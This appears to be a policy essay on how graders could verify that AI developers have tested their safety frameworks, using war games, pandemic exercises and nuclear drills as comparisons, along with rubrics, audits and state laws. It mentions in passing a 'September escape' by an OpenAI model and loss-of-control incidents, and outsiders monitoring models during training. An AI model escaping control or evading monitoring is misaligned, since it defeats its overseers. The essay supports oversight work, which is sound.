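A critic with real convictions can still lose if the people being tested control the rules. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined real troops with computer simulation. A Blue force representing the United States faced Red, a hostile military in the Persian Gulf region. Before the game, the head of the command said that Red would be free to win.

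Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. Blue had excellent equipment for intercepting communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet came close, Red launched a large number of missiles at once and attacked with swarms of small boats. In the simulation, 16 American warships sank.

The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. They then ordered Red to switch on its air defence radars, which allowed Blue to find and destroy them, and banned Red from shooting at the aircraft that brought in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest during the exercise. Blue won, and the Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its report that the restrictions on Red had eventually become so tight that the ending was scripted.

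Refloating the ships was defensible. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if Blue's defeat on the first day had stood, thousands of people would have spent nearly two weeks learning nothing. Real troops were also waiting to practise a landing, which required a fleet. A company would face the same choice if the player representing an attacker stole a model's weights in the first 20 minutes of a three-hour exercise. Restarting the scenario would be sensible, because the chief executive might not be free for another exercise for months.

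The restrictions on Red did more damage because they meant Blue's victory was no longer evidence that its plans would work against an opponent who was trying to win. Blue could still practise moving troops, so the organisers could have reported the first battle as the test result and everything after it as training. Instead, the command presented the exercise as support for its new ideas about warfare.

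AI companies have similar opportunities to restrict an opponent. OpenAI decided which week of July METR and Redwood Research would analyse, and Anthropic's red-teamers need some limits so that they don't damage systems that customers use. In a role-play, a facilitator can rule that the AI's clever plan fails. Such restrictions are often reasonable and shouldn't be banned, but the after-action report should list each one, including when the organisers imposed it, who asked for it and what the opponent had been about to do. Readers could then see, for example, whether the head of product requested a restriction just after the safeguards failed.

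Millennium Challenge is famous because it went so badly, which makes it poor evidence of how often organisers rig exercises. A company has less need than an army to rig an exercise openly, because it can choose an easy scenario or a lenient opponent from the start without anyone resigning over it.

### Exercise Cygnus

The organisers of Exercise Cygnus allowed it to produce an unwelcome result, but most of the problems it exposed weren't fixed in time. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency bodies and elsewhere rehearsed an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, which began in the pandemic's seventh week, up to half the population would fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual would die.

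The official report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability weren't sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One weakness was social care, which had little capacity to take in patients if hospitals had to discharge them to free up beds. The government had not published the report when a newspaper released a leaked copy in 2020.

According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed only eight of the 22 lessons by the time the pandemic arrived. It had set up a board to oversee the work, but then moved many of the responsible officials to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which had a fixed date and seemed more urgent.

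The share makes the exercise look somewhat worse than it was, because it counts a small document revision the same as a reform of social care. Some of the finished work proved useful, such as the emergency legislation officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Carrying out all 22 lessons still wouldn't have fully prepared the country for COVID-19, because they were about influenza.

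The organisers also limited the exercise by starting in week seven. By then the virus had already spread widely, so the players never had to decide whether to stop it at the border or trace the contacts of the first patients. Similarly, if an exercise at an AI company began with a confirmed result above a threshold, the players would not have to deal with the ambiguous test results that gave Anthropic so much trouble under its old policy.

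Cygnus also makes the success of CISA's playbook look less surprising. CISA owned the document that participants were criticising, so it could correct the text itself. The officials who ran Cygnus couldn't create places in care homes, because that took money and the cooperation of local authorities, and the benefit would come only if there was a pandemic. A safety team that runs an exercise at an AI company is between these two cases. It can rewrite an unclear clause by itself, but it can't give the duty engineer permission to stop a release, let alone leave thousands of chips idle for a weekend. Counting the repairs that the team makes in the first month would therefore overstate what the exercise achieved, because those are likely to be the easiest ones.

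A company has one advantage over a government because its chief executive can reassign people in a day. When Anthropic reassigned product engineers to security work in the spring of 2026, it let teams return only after they had met strict criteria. If the British government had applied that rule to its pandemic planners, more of the 22 lessons might have been finished by 2020. But the same power lets a chief executive take everyone off the repairs when a rival announces a launch. A good after-action report gives each repair an owner and a deadline, but these wouldn't prevent such a move. The company would also need a rule that somebody outside the product side must agree before the staff are reassigned.

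In 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of such exercises within three months and an action plan within six. Disclosure might have helped with Cygnus, since people outside the government couldn't ask about lessons they had never seen. An AI developer could follow the same timetable and leave out anything that would help an attacker. But six months is a long time in this industry, and Anthropic now revises its policy so often that the action plan could easily propose fixes to a rule that no longer exists.

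## How a grader could verify that a framework was tested

The public learned the findings of Exercise Cygnus because someone leaked the report. Graders of AI safety frameworks can't count on leaks, so they need another way to learn whether a developer has tested its framework and fixed what failed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is a starting point, although testing is only a small part of it.

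### Stress tests and drills in the rubric

The rubric has seven criteria, and a grader marks each one from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if people followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether people will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can judge both. Alaga and colleagues add 21 indicators to make these broad criteria concrete.

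The four indicators of robustness are stress testing, safety margins, redundant protections and regular revision, while drills come under compliance. A tabletop exercise fits under both robustness and compliance, so one grader might credit it twice and another not at all.

A bigger problem is that testing a framework hardly affects its grade. Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria, because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long. A framework with wide safety margins and frequent revisions could therefore get a good grade for robustness even if nobody had tested it.

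"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric. The cheapest is a survey, in which outside experts, preferably more than 20, read a framework and grade it. They can tell whether the text promises a test, but not whether the test took place. Averaging their grades makes the result depend less on one reader's taste, but it adds no information about what happened inside the company.

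In a Delphi study, the experts also see each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them at a workshop and may change their marks. An expert who has noticed that a clause on drills was removed from the latest version can tell the others. But the experts still have only the public record. Alaga and colleagues also warn that participants may move towards the leading experts' views instead of the best arguments.

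Auditors can read confidential documents, interview staff, and watch or run safety tests at the company's offices. An audit is the only one of the three methods that could establish that a drill took place. It is also the slowest and probably the most expensive, and it depends on the company's cooperation. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for four of the criteria. Robustness isn't one of them, but it seems to belong on the list, because an auditor who has read the notes from a pre-mortem knows much more about a framework's robustness than someone who has read only the framework.

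### What later graders have asked

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is specifically about exercises or tests of the framework, but the institute's survey of companies does ask about drills. In one question, companies can tick the elements of an emergency response they have in place. The options include a tested ability to return to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, a response plan with a named commander, and "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months".

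The Future of Life Institute (2025) had asked the same question a year earlier. Only three companies answered, according to the institute's list of respondents, and none of them claimed to have run a drill.

| Company | Answer in July 2025 | Answer in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Every element except a drill | Every element, including a drill |
| OpenAI | A description of its plans and a real rollback, but no drill | Almost the same description, but no drill |
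| xAI | Tested rollback and tested restrictions, but no drill | Didn't answer the survey |
| Anthropic | Didn't answer the survey | Links to its policies, but no drill |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Didn't answer the survey | No answer shown to this question |

All of these answers are unverified claims by the companies. Z.ai, the only company to claim a drill, may well have held one, but a ticked box doesn't show when it took place, what the scenario was or whether anyone senior took part. Z.ai also has no published framework, so the drill can't have tested one. A grader who awarded a point for each tick would put Z.ai ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have done more but described it in a form that is harder to score.

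In both years, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of an update that had made its model GPT-4o too flattering. This real reversal is better evidence than a drill would be that OpenAI's staff can switch a model back. But it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a catastrophic risk, because reversing an annoying product change doesn't show how fast the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive would agree to stop a dangerous and profitable model.

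A grader can't learn much about testing from the institute's letter grades either. In its December 2025 index, the institute gave each of the three leading companies a C+ for its safety framework. By July 2026, Anthropic had risen to a B-, OpenAI had kept its C+ and Google DeepMind had fallen to a C. Anthropic's grade rose in the same period that it most likely dropped its promise to run readiness exercises. The reviewers may have had good reasons for the higher grade, but they were marking four broad subjects, and one missing sentence about exercises is easy to overlook.

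Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks in more detail in December 2025. They grouped their 65 criteria under headings such as decision-making, challenge functions and audit, but no heading is about exercises or tests of the framework itself. They also caution that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. A company that promised an annual drill and never held it could get the same grades as one that did.

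Stelling and colleagues' method would still suit a grader of tests. For each of 780 judgements, they publish the score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the scores. They also calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the best practices would earn 75 percent and the median is 20. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries more easily than risk analysis practices. Exercises are a good candidate, because at least one industry has inspected them for decades.

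### Nuclear exercises with outside evaluators

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made emergency exercises a condition of running a nuclear power station. Every two years, the operator rehearses a serious accident, usually with state and local authorities. The commission's inspectors watch the operator's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates those authorities.

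Before the exercise, the parties agree on what each organisation will demonstrate and what it may simulate, so the evaluators know what to look for. A county, for instance, might have to show that it can warn residents but not have to evacuate them. Evaluators can check some of the operator's objectives just by timing them. Once the signs of an emergency are available, staff have 15 minutes to classify it and another 15 to notify the authorities. The commission tracks the share of these decisions that are accurate and on time, and a plant that falls below 90 percent can expect closer inspection.

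For most of the past decade, FEMA has sorted the failures it finds into two levels. A level 1 finding is a failure that casts doubt on whether the authorities could protect the public. They must correct it within about four months, often by repeating that part of the exercise in front of evaluators. They can normally wait until the next exercise to correct a level 2 finding.

The commission also gives operators a reason to look hard for weaknesses and report them honestly. The operator's own staff first write down what went wrong, and the inspectors compare this critique with what they saw. A weakness that the operator found and intends to fix counts for little against it, but a serious one that the critique leaves out can become a formal finding.

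Even so, the exercises became predictable. Staff learned that scenarios almost always ended in a large release of radiation, so they could prepare for the final decision before the evidence called for it. In 2011 the commission changed its rules to make operators vary their scenarios and include an armed attack and an accident with little or no release.

An evaluator at an AI company could adopt the stopwatch, the two levels and the comparison of critiques with little change. Judging the decisions would be harder. A nuclear operator classifies an emergency largely from instrument readings and a written table, so an evaluator can usually tell which classification was right. When an AI model passes some tests for a dangerous ability and fails others, two competent evaluators might disagree about whether the players should have stopped the launch, though they could still agree that nobody in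 the room had the authority to stop it. AI evaluators also have no power over developers comparable to a nuclear regulator's power to shut down a plant.

### A ladder of evidence

A company can give a grader evidence of testing that ranges from a promise to a full audit. The kinds of evidence below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to fake, though a determined company could fake any of them.

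| Evidence | What it adds | A way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Someone may later ask whether the company kept it | Leave "drill" undefined, or delete the clause before it matters |
| Statement that the test happened | The company has made a claim that could be false | Call an ordinary planning meeting an exercise |
| Date, scope and participants | A grader can judge whether the right people faced a relevant problem | List a chief executive who gave the welcome speech and left |
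| Findings and fixes | The test was capable of finding something | Report small faults that staff had already repaired |
| An outside observer | Someone independent saw how the players behaved | Rehearse in private and invite the observer to the second attempt |
| An auditor who checks the fixes | Something changed as a result | Rewrite the document but leave everyone's permissions as they were |

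A grader may learn the most by going beyond the list of participants to the findings. A company can truthfully publish the date of an exercise and an impressive list of names even if the scenario was easy. If it reports that the group found nothing wrong with a long and complicated policy, the scenario was probably too easy. Findings are also specific enough for employees to recognise false ones. For example, an engineer who knows that the company fixed a fault in March would notice a false claim that the exercise uncovered it in June.

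An observer makes it harder for a company to stage a good performance, especially if the company doesn't control every detail. The observer could choose one of the injects and keep it secret until the exercise, or pick the day from a two-month window. Either would be easy to arrange. The observer should also be free to interview players separately afterwards, because people who sat through the same meeting may disagree sharply about who was in charge.

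Auditors who check a fix should repeat the part of the drill that failed. Suppose a drill showed that the duty engineer lacked permission to stop a release, and a new policy now grants it. The auditor should send out a second mock result at a time of their choosing and see whether the release stops, because reading the policy wouldn't show whether it works in practice. Such an auditor could at least have told the British public which lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still unaddressed.

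None of this shows how hard the test was, so an auditor may confirm every detail of an exercise that was too easy to reveal anything.

### Secrecy

A grader who insisted on the full record of an exercise would probably get nothing. A redacted summary giving only the date, the most senior participants and the number of serious findings still open would answer many of the questions on the ladder.

A summary's weakness is that the company decides what to leave out. An outsider who has read both the summary and the full version can reduce this problem by stating whether the summary is misleading. METR did something similar in 2025 when it judged the redactions in Anthropic's risk report.

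A confidential audit goes further, because the auditor sees everything and the public sees only a short opinion. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is easier if the auditor states whether the company refused any request. An audit can be sound even if the company hides passages from the public, but if it hides them from the auditor too, the opinion covers only what the company chose to show. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports on OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors. Under the terms for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it selects the staff whom the assessors may interview. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, so the outlet isn't a neutral critic, but it takes these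 terms from Apollo's own announcement.

A company's lawyers may also object that an after-action report is a signed list of problems the company knew about, which an opponent in court could use against it. The risk is real. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers who read that might advise their clients to hold exercises without taking notes, or not to hold them. Regulators could weaken this incentive by copying the nuclear commission and treating a weakness more leniently if the company found it, recorded it and fixed it on time.

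### What a pass is worth

Suppose a grader believes there is a 60 percent chance that a framework has a serious flaw. The company then runs a test that would find such a flaw half the time and never raises a false alarm, and the framework passes.

Suppose that of 100 frameworks like this one, 60 have a serious flaw and the test misses 30 of those. The 40 sound frameworks all pass, so 30 of the 70 passing frameworks are flawed. Passing therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 60 percent to about 43 percent. If the test caught only 10 percent of the flawed frameworks, it would miss 54, and 54 of the 94 passing frameworks, or about 57 percent, would be flawed. The grader would then learn almost nothing from the company's certificate.

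In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the test detects it, the chance of a flaw after a pass is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. The same reasoning covers a few situations that a grader is more likely to face:

| What the grader knows | Chance of a serious flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| The test finds half of such flaws | 43% |
| The test finds a tenth of them | 57% |
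| The test is equally likely to be the hard one or the easy one | 51% |
| The test is hard, but there is an even chance that the company never held it and claimed a pass anyway | 53% |
| The framework passed two hard tests with unrelated blind spots | 27% |

The 60 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any developer. In the table's example, verifying a test and making it harder lower the grader's estimate by roughly similar amounts. Proof that a hard test took place lowers it from 53 to 43 percent, and learning that the test was hard rather than easy lowers it from 57 to 43 percent. A second test helps a lot if it covers different things, but it may add nothing if the same staff repeat last year's scenario.

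Graders would need to estimate how many flaws a test can find. The organisers could plant ten contradictions or missing deputies in a copy of the framework and count how many the players notice. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, so the count would overstate how well the test finds natural ones. But if the players found only one of the ten, a pass would not be good evidence that the framework is sound.

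Once a test uncovers a real flaw, the framework is known to be flawed until someone repairs it. A grader who marked the company down for that would encourage it to choose an easy test next time. It would be better to give a low mark only to a company that left the flaw unrepaired or whose exercises never found anything.

### Duties that could produce evidence

European and American rules already require some of the documents a grader would want. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI promises a yearly assessment in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but that assessment needn't include an exercise.

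OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is fairly close to a written pre-mortem. If officials obtained these lists of conditions, they could compare them with later incidents to see whether OpenAI had foreseen how its argument failed. This would be a demanding test of how well OpenAI anticipates failures, and the company wouldn't have to organise anything new.

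California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment. So a developer must explain its approach, but the state doesn't set a minimum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

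SB 53 may still make a company's statements somewhat more reliable, because it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading claims about how they implement their frameworks. A company that falsely reported a drill to satisfy a survey would be taking a legal risk. But it could avoid that risk by saying nothing, or by calling a modest discussion an exercise, which might not be materially false.

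Illinois goes furthest with SB 315. Large developers must pay for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted material reasonably needed for the work, under security rules. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. The developer must send the report to the state's emergency management agency and publish a redacted version with a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

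Giving the auditor full access and everyone else a redacted report answers most of the secrecy objection. The remaining limitation is the scope of the audit, which two law firms describe differently. Skadden reads the law as covering compliance with all of the act's obligations, plus an assessment of the related internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. On the broader reading, an auditor could reasonably ask for the records of an exercise as evidence that the controls work. On the narrower one, the auditor would mainly compare the company's behaviour with its framework, and a company whose framework promises no exercise can't fail for not having held one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed that promise from their main policies, so even a thorough Illinois audit could leave out exercises entirely.

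Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the employee must get monthly updates, and officers and directors must get a quarterly summary. An employee who saw the company fake an exercise could report it through this channel, and the board should eventually hear about it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, could produce evidence sooner. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: each company operates technical controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems. Most companies would need to add little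 to test a decision procedure as well, since the people responsible for findings and repairs would already be in place.

The signatories agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired at the end of the year would have about a month before that review, which is hardly enough time to test a large company's controls. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, Business Standard reports. A company that hired a lenient auditor could therefore claim compliance as truthfully as one that hired a demanding auditor.

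### OpenAI and Anthropic on the ladder

| Case | Strongest public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly drills | A promise, withdrawn in April 2025 | Any statement that a drill took place |
| Anthropic's readiness exercises | A promise, absent from the July 2026 policy | Any statement that an exercise took place |
| OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident | A result from the company | An outside observer, and a person who has to decide |
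| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | An outside reviewer's findings and its opinion of the revised text | A lasting check on whether practices changed |

Anthropic's two rows are far apart because they concern different tests. Its readiness exercises would have tested how quickly people act, while METR examined an argument about risk. METR's evidence covers the fixes as well as the findings, because METR saw Anthropic's corrected claims about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. The ladder's last step would require someone to go back and check the training itself.

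OpenAI's drills and Anthropic's exercises rank below Z.ai's because only Z.ai's comes with a claim that it happened. A grader who gives credit for drills therefore has no public basis for giving any to OpenAI or Anthropic. This ranking doesn't show that Z.ai is better prepared, and OpenAI's conduct in real incidents is a more useful guide to its readiness than whether it gets credit for drills.

OpenAI may soon provide better evidence about some of its safeguards. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study AI models. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings.

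Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Mother Jones adds that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so later ones could be broader.

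For a grader of frameworks, what the assessments cover matters as much as the access assessors get. As ITPro describes them, all four mainly cover models, training and technical safeguards, and none is meant to test who decides how to respond to an alarm. Apollo's may come closest, because the material it will receive includes "intervention records". If these show what staff did after a monitor flagged a model, Apollo could measure how long staff took to decide. OpenAI left that time out of its own figures for the September escape and the Control Room.

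The Future of Life Institute could learn more from its next survey without any new access to companies. After the question about drills, it could ask when the drill took place, who played the chief executive, and how many of the resulting fixes are unfinished. A company that had held a proper exercise could answer in five minutes, and the institute could list the companies that declined to answer.
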